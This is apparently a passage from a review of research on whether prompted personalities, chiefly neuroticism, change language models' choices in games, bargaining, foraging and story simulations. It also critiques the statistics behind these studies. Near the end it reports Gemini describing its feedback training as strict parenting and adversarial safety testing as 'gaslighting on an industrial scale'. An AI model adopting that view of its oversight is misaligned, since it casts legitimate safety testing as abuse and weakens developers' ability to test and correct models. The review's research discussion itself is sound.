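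A task can test a persona only if the trait should affect behavior in it, which researchers usually judge from studies of humans. *M3-BENCH* (2026) lists several signs of neuroticism in games where players' interests partly conflict: abrupt changes after a bad outcome, excessive retaliation, an early end to cooperation, and hedging. Hedging is cautious while excessive retaliation is not, so an experimenter who would accept any of these signs could count almost any result as a success. Experimenters therefore have to choose the measure and its expected direction before the first run.

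In people, the link between personality and behavior may also depend on conditions that a model never faces. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 study by Lönnqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. People low in neuroticism cooperated more, but only when they played for real money. A model wins no money whether the stakes are described as real or hypothetical. If it perfectly imitated people playing for hypothetical money, neuroticism would have no effect on its choices.

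The task also has to leave the choice open. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted a gamble called the Columbia Card Task, in which the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards add points, and a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. Suppose there is one bad card, good cards are worth 10 points and the bad one costs 100. After *k* good cards, the next one is worth turning as long as

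10 × (31 − *k*) > 100,

which holds until *k* reaches 21. The prompt gives the number and value of the cards and tells the model to maximise its total points. A model that does this arithmetic will stop after 21 cards whichever character it is playing, and a null result would then reflect the instructions more than the persona.

The questionnaire is still useful for checking the prompt. *More Than Just Style* (2026) uses one to confirm that a personality preference took effect, and uses lotteries, delayed payments and bargaining to test whether it changed any decisions.

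### Self-reports and choices in twelve models

Han and colleagues first tested the effect of post-training by giving six small base models and their instruction-tuned versions the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three neutral system prompts and three temperatures. The tuned models scored lower on neuroticism and higher on openness and agreeableness. Their neuroticism scores also varied less between runs, and Han and colleagues reported that variability across the Big Five fell by 40% overall. Low neuroticism was associated with high self-regulation in the tuned models, as it is in people, but not reliably in the base models.

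Part of this apparent settling of personality during post-training could come from base models answering almost at random. A model that does so will average about 3 on a five-point scale and vary a lot. If tuning teaches it to answer consistently near the calm end, both its average and its variability will fall. Random answering is a realistic possibility, since Serapio-García and colleagues found a reliability of 0.00 for neuroticism in one base model. The comparison is good evidence that post-training changes how models describe themselves, but it does little to show that base models are more anxious.

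The size of the drop is also less clear than it seems. Han and colleagues describe tuned models as about one standard deviation lower in neuroticism, but this comes from a coefficient of −1.20 in a logistic regression that used trait scores to predict whether a model was tuned. With the other traits held equal, a neuroticism score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model is tuned by *e*^−1.20, or 0.30. This is a strong association, but it doesn't measure the difference between the two groups' average scores.

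They then tested behaviour in the six small tuned models and six large ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. The card task measured risk-taking. A word-association test measured stereotyping by having the model assign words such as "love" and "hatred" to one of two social groups. They used factual questions to measure whether the model was overconfident and whether it reported the same confidence when it saw its own answer again. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer yes or no to a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

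For each model and measure, Han and colleagues estimated how behaviour varied with each self-reported trait and compared the direction with findings in people. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their percentages for individual traits imply about 84 significant links out of 350, with 44 in the human direction. The results were worst for neuroticism, where only 18% of links were significant and just 30% of those matched the human direction.

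Finally, they gave the models an agreeable persona, such as a character who is "agreeable, supportive, compassionate". They again used logistic regressions, this time to predict whether the persona was in the prompt. Self-reported agreeableness on the questionnaire strongly predicted this, with a coefficient of 3.95, meaning that a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 52. Sycophancy, the behavioural measure, barely predicted it, with a coefficient of 0.03, so the same rise multiplied the odds by 1.03.

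The null result for sycophancy did not hold for every style of persona prompt. Across the three styles, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant for at least one. A persona with high self-regulation also changed self-reports without reliably changing risk-taking. Han and colleagues did not test a neurotic persona, so their persona results apply to neuroticism only by analogy.

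### How far the negative result reaches

In larger models, more of the links ran in the same direction as in humans. The share was between 43% and 50% in the smaller Llama and Qwen models, compared with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly above chance. All twelve models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for models that first reason about what a character would do.

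Another reply is that human traits also predict single acts weakly, at correlations of about .20. With 27 runs of a model, a simple correlation has to reach about .38 to be significant. A true correlation of .20 would therefore be significant in only about one test in six, so the 24% figure is not evidence against links as strong as those in people. The signs of the correlations are harder to explain this way. If the true correlation were .20, about 84% of the estimates and nearly all of the significant ones would have the right sign, but Han and colleagues found 52%.

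But the study's design made a human-like result unlikely. The 27 runs of a model differed only in a bland system prompt, the temperature and chance, none of which was meant to make the model more neurotic on some runs than others. The test is a bit like asking whether a person who rates their worry slightly higher on Tuesday takes fewer risks that day. Comparing runs of the same model doesn't show whether a model with high default neuroticism behaves differently from a calmer one.

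Most of the same team later tested eleven models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using questions about specific behaviours alongside the Big Five. Only 3 of 88 links between Big Five scores and behaviour were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and only one was in the expected direction. The specific questions predicted behaviour better when they were in the same conversation as the task, but the link disappeared in nine of the eleven models when the two were in separate conversations.

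The researchers then tried to restore the link between self-reports and behaviour with 30 detailed character descriptions. These made self-reports more consistent across conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but they did not restore the link in any of the nine models. This is a more serious problem for personas than the original result, because here the questions closely matched the behaviour and the personas still steadied only the self-reports.

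These tasks may be poor tests of a persona's effect, though. The card task can reduce to arithmetic, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that human research gives no clear prediction for neuroticism and risk-taking. In the sycophancy task, a "compassionate" character might feel more for the people in the dilemma than for the user who disagrees about it. A persona that doesn't change choices in these tasks could still change other choices.

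### One game told as three stories

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a persona's effect on behaviour survives a change of setting. It uses three text games with the same decision structure. The model plays a student tracing a disease outbreak on an island in the first, a support engineer with a faulty IT system in the second, and a detective looking for a stolen diamond in the third. Each game has four stages and the same four kinds of action: read a document, talk to a character, run a test, or move to another place. The model can use each source only once per stage, and it keeps only its last answer from one stage to the next.

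The ten personas described learning styles, not Big Five traits. For example, one character prefers conversation, another reads methodically, and another thinks about the big picture. Each description was about 80 words long and stayed the same in every game. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B played 1,890 sessions in total. The table gives the average share of actions that went to reading, talking and testing, as a range across the three models. The remaining actions were moves.

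| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 21–27% | 29–39% | 3–6% |
| IT fault | 52–63% | 6–8% | 4–7% |
| Diamond theft | 36–46% | 14–21% | 14–19% |

For these three kinds of action, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona. Across all four kinds, the persona explained more than the story only for how often Llama moved around, and the difference was small (25% to 21%). Wang and colleagues think the models learned these habits from training text, in which doctors consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. The habits weren't always good strategy. All three models did better in the IT game when they read more, but GPT-4o did worse in the outbreak game when it talked more.

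The ratio, like any share of variance, depends on what the experimenter chose to compare. Several of the personas, such as the confident decision-maker, don't imply reading, talking or testing, so there was little reason to expect them to differ on those actions. Within a single story, personas explained up to 64% of the variance, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. The personas therefore did change what the model did, but it is unclear whether the same persona had the same effect in other stories.

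Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the persona from 16 features of a session's behaviour. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier was right about 32% of the time on the story it had learned from and 10.4% of the time on a different story.

This near-chance figure makes the personas look less portable than they were. In four of the six pairings of stories, the classifier labelled 71% to 97% of sessions as the conversational persona, probably because the change of story had shifted all the sessions at once. Funder's relative consistency suggests a fairer test, which is whether the persona that talks most in one story still talks most in another. Wang and colleagues have a measure of this kind. They subtract each story's average from every feature, divide by the spread, and correlate a persona's profile between each pair of stories. Its consistency is the mean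 of the three correlations:

*C* = (*r*₁₂ + *r*₁₃ + *r*₂₃) / 3.

The conversational persona averaged 0.44 across the three models and reached 0.80 in Llama. The big-picture persona averaged −0.13, so it had no stable signature.

### Behavioural anchors

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call behavioural anchors. Unlike "high-level thinking", "prefers conversation" points to one of the four actions. They count a feature as an anchor if the persona departs from the story's average on it in the same direction in all three games, by at least 0.3 standard deviations. The number of anchors explained 65% of the variance in consistency.

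That figure is partly circular, because a persona with many features that depart consistently will have a high consistency score almost by definition. Counting the action words in each description avoids this problem, but the count did not significantly predict how well the classifier recognised a persona in a new story. For example, the description of the persona that skims and moves on contains none of the action words counted, yet that persona was one of the more recognisable.

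Their experiment with rewording is better evidence. They rewrote the conversational persona to keep its outlook but remove its concrete words, so that "conversation and discussion" became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". In GPT-4o, consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01, the 95% drop that the abstract reports. The persona's extra talking also shrank in every story. In the IT game, for instance, it fell from 0.88 to 0.34 standard deviations above average.

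The new version is both abstract and full of jargon, and a model may respond less to jargon because it is rare. A plain but abstract version, such as "values understanding things together with others", would help separate the effect of abstraction from that of rare wording. Rewording another persona, the one that covers every source, cut its consistency from 0.86 to 0.37. But the same persona scored about zero with the same model in the main experiment, so the size of that drop is hard to trust.

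Direct instructions did not cancel the story's effect. When the prompt told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, that type became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points. Replacing the action verbs with meaningless codes did not weaken the story's influence either. In the outbreak game, the share of talking rose from 31% to 52% when the model saw only a code for it. Wang and colleagues also correctly predicted that a fourth story, set in a restaurant kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the other three.

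A neurotic persona would probably lead to different behavior across these games, because being anxious doesn't determine whether a model reads, talks or tests. An anxious engineer might reread the logs, while an anxious student might keep asking for reassurance. Their behavior would look inconsistent on these measures even though it came from the same trait.

### Disagreeable agents in teams

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, prompted every agent in a team to be disagreeable, using the adjective method of Serapio-García and colleagues (e.g. "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish"). Teams of three wrote computer games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs haggled over the price of a product.

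The prompts changed how the agents talked. In GPT-4o's coding teams, questions, disagreements and suggestions rose from 44% of communicative acts to 93%, and acknowledgements of other agents' contributions nearly disappeared. The coding results changed much less. Of the four models, only Grok-3 reached significantly fewer milestones, down from 14.4 to 10.9. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code limits the damage because it must satisfy the same formal rules however rudely the agents discuss it. But this part of the study used only five tasks, and the confidence interval for Claude includes large effects in both directions, so the study could easily have missed a real decline.

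Performance fell more in research and bargaining. Keluskar and colleagues also tried a neutral version of the persona, someone "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus", to find out whether hostile wording was responsible.

| Model | Research milestones: no trait | Hostile wording | Neutral wording | Deals reached: no trait | Hostile wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
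| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 31% | 0% | 10% |
| Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | – | – | – |

Grok-3 reached no deals in any condition, so its bargaining rates are uninformative. In the research task, the neutral wording removed most of the damage for GPT-4o's teams but very little for DeepSeek's and Grok-3's, and Claude's research was never harmed. The damage would therefore have seemed to come from the hostile adjectives if only GPT-4o had been tested, and from low agreeableness itself if only DeepSeek had been. The neutral version may also describe a milder person, so part of the difference between the wordings could come from the strength of the trait.

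Bargaining may have collapsed simply because the agents refused to take part. To check, Keluskar and colleagues told another set of agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. GPT-4o's disagreeable agents moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the 95% for agents with no trait, while the agents told never to accept did so in 63%. The disagreeable agents were bargaining fairly normally and then declining to make a deal. This rules out the explanation that the persona worked only as an instruction never to accept, but "uncooperative" and "selfish" are themselves close to instructions about whether to accept an offer.

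High agreeableness roughly doubled the deal rates of GPT-4o and Claude, to 71% and 60%, but hardly changed how teams communicated. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the small change in communication to post-training, which leaves agreeableness little room to rise. Results also depended on which agent was disagreeable. GPT-4o research teams with one disagreeable agent reached 9.7 milestones when that agent was in the lead position and 4.2 when it came next.

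### Cooperation, sharing and neuroticism in games

Leon and colleagues are among the few to test anxious characters in a game. Four small open models played 15 rounds of Split or Steal, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, as each of 20 characters. If both players split, they get 3 points each. If both steal, they get 1 each. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The opponent was always GPT-4.1 mini, with a fixed prompt that set no strategy.

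Both players chose to split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split almost every time, regardless of the character, while two versions of Gemma varied more. Characters high in neuroticism mostly cooperated, though they stole from a cooperative opponent more often than trusting or dutiful characters did.

That difference is hard to attribute to neuroticism because agreeableness also varies from high to low within the group, which includes an anxious researcher who fears hurting others and an unemployed man who thinks of himself first. One character is even described as retaliating when betrayed. Leon and colleagues also point out that the opponent's lack of a strategy may have encouraged cooperation, and that Ministral often announced its decision before the opponent had chosen.

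*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) gives a clearer estimate, from a simulation in which Gemini 2.0 Flash agents moved around and chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Assigned neuroticism correlated with cooperation at −.23, which is about 5% of the variance and about as strong as the links between human traits and single measures of behaviour. But unlike people high in neuroticism, who tended to switch strategies often, the agents kept theirs and moved away from others.

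The dictator game tests generosity more directly, by having a player decide how much of $100 to give to an anonymous co-worker. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) found that models gave more when prompted to be more agreeable or more honest and humble. The link was stronger for honesty and humility, as it is in people.

### Risk-taking and test accuracy

The strongest effect on behaviour comes from a task about risk. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had Llama 3.3 70B forage at one of nine locations. Rewards and the chance of a predator attack both grew towards the far end, and the agent had to learn the chance of attack from experience. The personas stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it.

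| Persona | Average location (1–9) | Caught by the predator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.26 | 24% |
| Risk-averse | 3.11 | 15% |
| Risk-neutral | 4.45 | 27% |
| Risk-seeking | 7.18 | 58% |

Based on the published means and standard deviations, the persona explained about 88% of the variance in location among the 800 agents that had one. This is close to the share that personas explained in the ADHD self-reports, so a persona can control choices about as strongly as questionnaire answers. However, Okada and colleagues tested only one model, and they had picked these three personas from eight for being well separated. Foraging in pairs also changed where the agents went, with cautious agents moving outward and bold ones moving back.

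Accuracy on standard tests is a different kind of behaviour, because the right answer doesn't depend on the persona. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered each Big Five trait in small open models and tested them on six benchmarks. They induced the traits by changing the activity of selected neurons, so the results may not carry over to prompts.

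In the four models of similar size, all ten trait settings improved average performance on a test of following instructions, by 11 to 15 points, and all ten worsened it on a set of hard reasoning problems. Since high and low settings of the same trait moved accuracy in the same direction, most of this effect probably came from disturbing the network rather than from the trait. The gap between a trait's high and low settings is more informative, and it averaged 12.0 points for openness and 4.0 for neuroticism. Neuroticism had the smallest gap of the five traits, although prompts moved it most in GPT-5.2's dialogues, but the two studies used different models and methods. High neuroticism lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on average, as research on anxiety in people would predict, but accuracy moved in that direction in only 57% of comparisons.

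### When a persona reaches behaviour

Personas changed behaviour most when their wording nearly named the choice. An intention to avoid risk applies directly to a foraging task with a predator, "uncooperative" to whether to accept an offer, and "conversation" to whether to talk. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) suggests why broader descriptions have less effect. When a model turned its persona straight into rules for playing a strategy game, the rules differed little between personas. They matched the personas much better when the model first filled in a personality questionnaire and the rules came from its answers.

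The test also needs a choice that the situation doesn't already settle. Phi-4 chose to split almost every time, whatever character it was given. Wang and colleagues' instruction to run more tests had no effect in the murder-mystery setting of the diamond theft, where the story already encouraged testing.

The more directly a persona names an action, the less its success shows about a trait. A model that avoids risks after reading that it avoids risks has only followed an instruction. That is enough for a developer who wants a cautious agent, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model plays a neurotic person also needs to see the trait in situations the persona's description doesn't cover. The evidence that neuroticism appears in such situations is thin, consisting of a correlation of −.23 in one simulation and a group of mostly cooperative characters who differed in other ways.

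A better test would give several models two personas with the same neuroticism score on a questionnaire. One prompt would describe only how the character reacts to a late reply or a cancelled plan, and the other would add that the character avoids risks. A reserved but calm persona would again control for low extraversion. The models would play a foraging task and a bargaining task as each persona, in at least two stories, and the researcher would predict the direction of every effect in advance. If only the persona described as avoiding risks foraged more cautiously, the model would be following the prompt as an instruction. If the other anxious persona also foraged more cautiously, and its bargaining changed as predicted in every story, neuroticism would be affecting choices that the prompt had not described.

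## Removing the persona to see what the model contributes

When a persona changes few of a model's choices, it may be too weak, or it may describe what the model would have done anyway. To find out which, researchers remove the persona. They can leave it out from the start and measure the model's default profile, or they can let the model play a character for a while, delete the persona just before one decision, and see whether the choice changes.

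### The model with no persona

*PTCBENCH* measures default profiles with the NEO-FFI, a questionnaire that scores each trait from 12 to 60. With no trait in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 28 to 33 for neuroticism and 46 to 50 for openness and conscientiousness. A neuroticism score of 28 is an average answer of 2.3 on a five-point scale, which is calm but well above the minimum. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.5 for neuroticism when prompted with a persona low in that trait.

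These defaults were repeatable, though a single run was less reliable than an average of several. For GPT-4o-mini, reliability was 0.67 for one run and 0.91 for the mean of five. The researchers reran any trials whose averaged reliability was 0.8 or below, so the published scores come from runs that agreed with one another.

The prompt for this condition still told the model to be itself and to consider the context of a personality test. Salecha and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when its input showed that it was taking such a test, so the instruction may partly explain the model's calm answers.

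The researchers then told the models where they were or what was happening in their lives, and gave them the questionnaire again. Telling GPT-4o-mini that it was going through a divorce raised its neuroticism by 11.6 points and lowered its extraversion by 10.3. GPT-OSS-120b's neuroticism rose by as much as 17.9 points after negative events. *PTCBENCH* describes these shifts as much larger than people's, but its figures are too inconsistent to support the comparison. One table gives Claude's average shift after a divorce as 0.07, while the text describes drops of more than 12 points in two traits.

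Telling a model that it is getting divorced gives it a human life, so a prompt meant to change only the situation adds a persona too. The divorce prompt also asked GPT-4o-mini to immerse itself in the situation and showed it its earlier scores. The results show that the model can answer as an upset divorcee, but not that its default profile is fragile.

The software around a model can matter as much as the setting. *PTCBENCH* includes two agents that run on GPT-4o-mini, built with the AutoGen and CAMEL frameworks. When told it was in various everyday places, GPT-4o-mini alone typically lost about 2 points of conscientiousness, while the AutoGen agent lost nearly 20 in several of them. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from what the framework adds to the prompt or how it handles the conversation. A model's default traits, as measured in a plain chat, may therefore not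 match those of an agent built on it.

Researchers have to give people and models the same test to say whether a model's default is calm by human standards. Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff did so in a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, which Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz summarises in *Chatbots with personality?* They questioned seven models ten times each and 70 people once, all in German, with questionnaires and open questions about interests, hopes and typical behaviour under stress. The models described themselves in much the same way each time, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

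Ten people and six chatbots then rated the personality of each text's writer. The human raters gave the models higher scores than the human writers on every trait, especially emotional stability. This partly supports the self-reports, but the raters were reading self-descriptions, not watching behaviour. They could also tell which texts came from a model 83% of the time, and may have rated a text as calm because they recognised a chatbot. The human writers wrote more about feelings and relationships, which gave them more chances to sound worried.

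Models' scores also changed with the language of the test in *Cultural bias or universal traits?* (2026), published in *Royal Society Open Science*. A profile measured only in German may therefore not describe the traits a model expresses in English.

### An assistant is already a character

When the prompt names no persona, the model still answers as the assistant character its developers created in post-training, so removing a persona doesn't leave a neutral model. Some researchers try to locate this character in the network's internal activity, along what they call the Assistant Axis. A base model isn't neutral either, because it continues a text in whatever voice the text suggests.

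The default assistant is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether a persona is worth writing, because it is what users would otherwise get. But it is poor evidence of how the network would behave without post-training. The meaning of "no persona" varies between experiments, from an empty system prompt to an instruction to the model to be itself, so researchers should publish the exact prompt they used.

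### Deleting the persona before a decision

A default profile describes a model in general, but it doesn't show whether the persona affected a particular choice. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this at thousands of decisions in simulated stories. They took 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the models showed memory of them. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through and had GPT-5.6 Sol turn the text up to that point into a setting, plus a persona for each main character that covered traits, manner of speech, relationships, private knowledge and goals.

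Six models played the main characters in every story: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the world around them and played the minor characters, and nobody directed the plot. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked out 3,846 decisions with consequences and labelled each action by how hard the character pushed:

- yield: give way or back down
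- hold: wait, watch or put off acting
- press: pursue the goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating
- oppose: refuse, accuse or make demands
- cross: use force, threats, theft or deception

For each decision, Zhang and colleagues replaced the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story." They kept the character's name, location, factual memories and everything that had happened so far, and had the same model act again. The judge also read the persona and the situation, without seeing what the character did, and chose the label that best fitted the persona. It could add one neighbouring label if the persona clearly supported it.

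A persona can affect a choice only if the model can still recall it. Zhang and colleagues therefore interviewed each character at five points in the story, using copies of the conversation so that the interviews could not affect the plot. Average grades for knowledge, relationships and traits ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100. Depending on the model, 17% to 34% of characters failed a stricter check, and excluding them reduced the number of decisions from 3,846 to 2,824.

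They describe a choice as the product of two factors:

*π*(*a* | *c*, *h*) ∝ *q*(*a* | *c*, *h*) × *w*(*a* | *h*).

Here *π* is the probability of action *a*, given persona *c* and the story so far, *h*. The factor *q* is how strongly the persona favours the action, and *w* is how ready the model is to produce it whatever the persona. Deleting the persona makes *q* the same for every action and leaves approximately *w*. These invented numbers show how the factors combine for a ruthless character:

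| Action | Persona, *q* | Model, *w* | *q* × *w* | Probability with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 3% |
| Hold | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 9% |
| Press | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.090 | 57% |
| Oppose | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 23% |
| Cross | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 8% |

The persona most strongly favours crossing a line, raising the chance of it from 3% to 8%. The character will still usually press on by ordinary means, because the model's own tendency to do so is much stronger. If *w* were zero for an action, no persona could produce it.

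For any one persona, we can make the equation true by dividing the observed probabilities by *w* and calling the result *q*, so it is a real claim only if *w* stays the same when the model plays someone else. Zhang and colleagues assume this without testing it. The ADHD experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it, because the differences between models changed from one persona to another.

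### Obeying a persona without needing it

Zhang and colleagues use two measures. Adherence is the share of decisions in which the action fits the persona. Efficacy is the share in which the action fits the persona and also differs from what the model did with the persona deleted. Imagine an anxious clerk who gives way to authority and hides his mistakes:

| Decision | Fits the persona | With persona | Persona deleted | Obeyed? | Changed? |
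|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks him to carry a parcel | Hold | Hold | Hold | Yes | No |
| Two neighbours start to fight | Hold | Hold | Hold | Yes | No |
| The landlord raises the rent | Yield | Yield | Press | Yes | Yes |
| His manager asks who lost a file | Cross (lie) | Press (own up) | Press (own up) | No | No |

The clerk follows his persona in three of four decisions, so adherence is 75%. The persona made a difference only when the landlord raised the rent, so efficacy is 25%. In the first two decisions, the model would have been just as cautious without the anxious persona. Someone who measured only adherence would attribute all three decisions to the persona.

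The real results have a similar pattern. This table divides each model's decisions into the four possible outcomes, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Obeyed, same as default | Obeyed, different from default | Not obeyed, same as default | Not obeyed, different from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 16% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76% | 7% | 11% | 6% |
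| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% | 18% | 6% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 16% | 8% | 8% |

Adherence is between 80% and 86%, but efficacy is only 7% to 18%. In about three-quarters of decisions, the action the model took without the persona prompt already fit the persona. When it did not, five of the models followed the persona 54% to 68% of the time, and Gemini did so 36% of the time.

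In one story, for example, the lady of a manor orders two visitors into separate rooms. One visitor, Caspar, has a persona that values solidarity, and he refuses to leave his companion. With the persona deleted, GPT-5.5 had him walk towards the room as told while looking for exits. The lady, Isolde, has a persona that puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so in every interview. But Claude had her back away from a forceful act that her persona called for, both with the persona and with it deleted.

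Isolde's case resembles the gap between self-reports and behaviour in questionnaire studies. Across characters, the correlation between interview scores for traits and efficacy was between −0.22 and 0.09, depending on the model. Most interview scores were close to the maximum, which would weaken any correlation. But under Claude, Gemini and Qwen, the characters who failed the interview check followed their personas slightly more often than those who passed. Since adherence depends so little on whether the model can describe its character, it probably comes more from the model's default behaviour than from the persona.

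### How many choices the persona changed

The finding that personas changed fewer than one choice in five doesn't measure their total influence, because Zhang and colleagues deleted each persona only at the last moment, after it had influenced everything the character had said and done. A model that has read ten rounds of Caspar standing by his companion can infer his likely next choice without a description of him.

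They also ran all 40 stories with GPT-5.5 without personas, then graded the characters against the omitted personas. The average score for traits was still 79, compared with 96 when the model had the personas, so the story alone conveyed much of each character. Facts are also hard to separate from personality. The memories listed for Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter, include wanting to understand a magical source of water more than anything. If the deletion leaves entries like that in place, it also leaves part of her motivation.

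For this reason, Zhang and colleagues treat efficacy as a lower bound on the share of actions the persona changed, and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 86%. The bounds depend on two assumptions:

1. If the persona changed an action, the action fits the persona.
2. If the persona made no difference, deleting it gives the same label.

Together, these assumptions imply that any action that differs from the default must fit the persona. The last column of the results table should then be zero, but its values range from 6% to 9%, so at least one assumption fails in those cases. Chance is a likely reason, because the models sampled their actions with some randomness and running the same prompt twice could give two different labels. Chance would also create some of the cases counted as efficacy, so even the lower bound may be too high, particularly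 for Gemini, whose efficacy is only 7%.

Rerunning each decision with the persona still in place would measure this noise. If the label changed in 10% of those reruns, much of an efficacy of 16% could be chance. The judge model may also inflate the measured efficacy. In a sample that deliberately included many disagreements, efficacy was 18% using labels from the three human annotators, all members of the research team, and 25% using the judge's labels.

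The five labels also leave out a lot of detail. An anxious man who freezes and a calm one who decides to wait both count as "hold", so the analysis treats them as the same. Efficacy measures whether the persona changed how forcefully a character acted, but not whether it changed tone, reasons or choice of words, where earlier experiments found the strongest effects of neurotic personas.

### Whether the model holds characters back

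Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is and the model limits how forcefully the character acts. Without the persona, the model acted less forcefully than the persona called for on one decision in six, and more forcefully on one in ten. Restoring the persona moved actions up the five-step scale by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 steps in five of the models, and by 0.03 in Gemini. So the default was slightly more cautious overall than these personas.

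The next table pools the six models and groups decisions by the label that best fitted the persona. The column for stronger actions is 100% minus the published figures.

| Persona calls for | Share of decisions | Followed | Weaker action | Stronger action | Default matches the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% | 59% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% | 66% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% | 80% |
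| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% | 70% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 66% |

The main evidence for a ceiling is that characters fell short on 20% of the decisions that called for crossing a line. But "cross" is the strongest label, so any departure from it has to count as weaker. Similarly, "yield" is the weakest label, so any departure from it has to count as stronger, and those departures were more common. When the rows are weighted by their share of decisions, characters acted more forcefully than their persona called for about 10% of the time and less forcefully about 7% of the time.

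This seems to be a pull towards the middle of the scale, where characters pursue their goals by ordinary means, rather than a ceiling. With the persona deleted, the models still crossed a line in 66% of the decisions where the persona called for it, presumably because the story was already heading that way. The top of the table matters most for anyone simulating neurotic people, because the models were least likely to follow personas that called for backing down or waiting, though these account for only about a tenth of the decisions.

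The endings of the stories seem to be stronger evidence of caution. The human authors had settled the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals, but only 7 of the 240 simulations with personas ended with a goal achieved, and about half ended in a standstill. In one original, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, but under all six models she neither accepted nor refused it. When GPT-5.5 played the stories without personas, they strayed further from the originals in how eventful they were and how close the conflict came to being settled, so the personas did help move the plot forward.

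However, 102 of the 240 simulations were still developing when they ran out of rounds or time, so we can't know how they would have ended. No one planned an ending for the simulations, either, as an author would. The prompt for every character, with or without a persona, also said that "caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting, or de-escalation are all acceptable" if true to the character, and told the model never to add drama for its own sake. All six models received this instruction, so it could explain part of the caution they shared. Replacing it with a sentence that also permits boldness would show how much of the caution comes from the models themselves.

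### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) tried to get past the assistant's usual manner by telling ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients. The researchers assured the models that they could trust their therapist and asked them questions written for human clients about early years, relationships and fears. They then gave the models more than 20 psychological questionnaires.

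Grok and Gemini described their training as a difficult childhood, although the questions had not mentioned training. Gemini compared learning from human feedback to having strict parents, and called adversarial safety testing "gaslighting on an industrial scale". ChatGPT's answers were more guarded, and Claude refused to act as a client. Khadangi and colleagues argued that such coherent and distinctive stories went beyond role-play and reflected self-models that the systems had internalised, though they did not claim that the models suffer.

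The questionnaire scores only weakly support this. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a questionnaire when they saw all of it at once, and then gave answers that indicated few symptoms. The neuroticism scores also conflict with the worry scores. In one configuration, ChatGPT had the lowest possible worry score, 16 on a scale of 16 to 80, and a neuroticism score of 3.8. In another, Gemini had the highest possible worry score and a neuroticism score of 2.1. Since worry is part of neuroticism, the published neuroticism scores most likely measure emotional stability.

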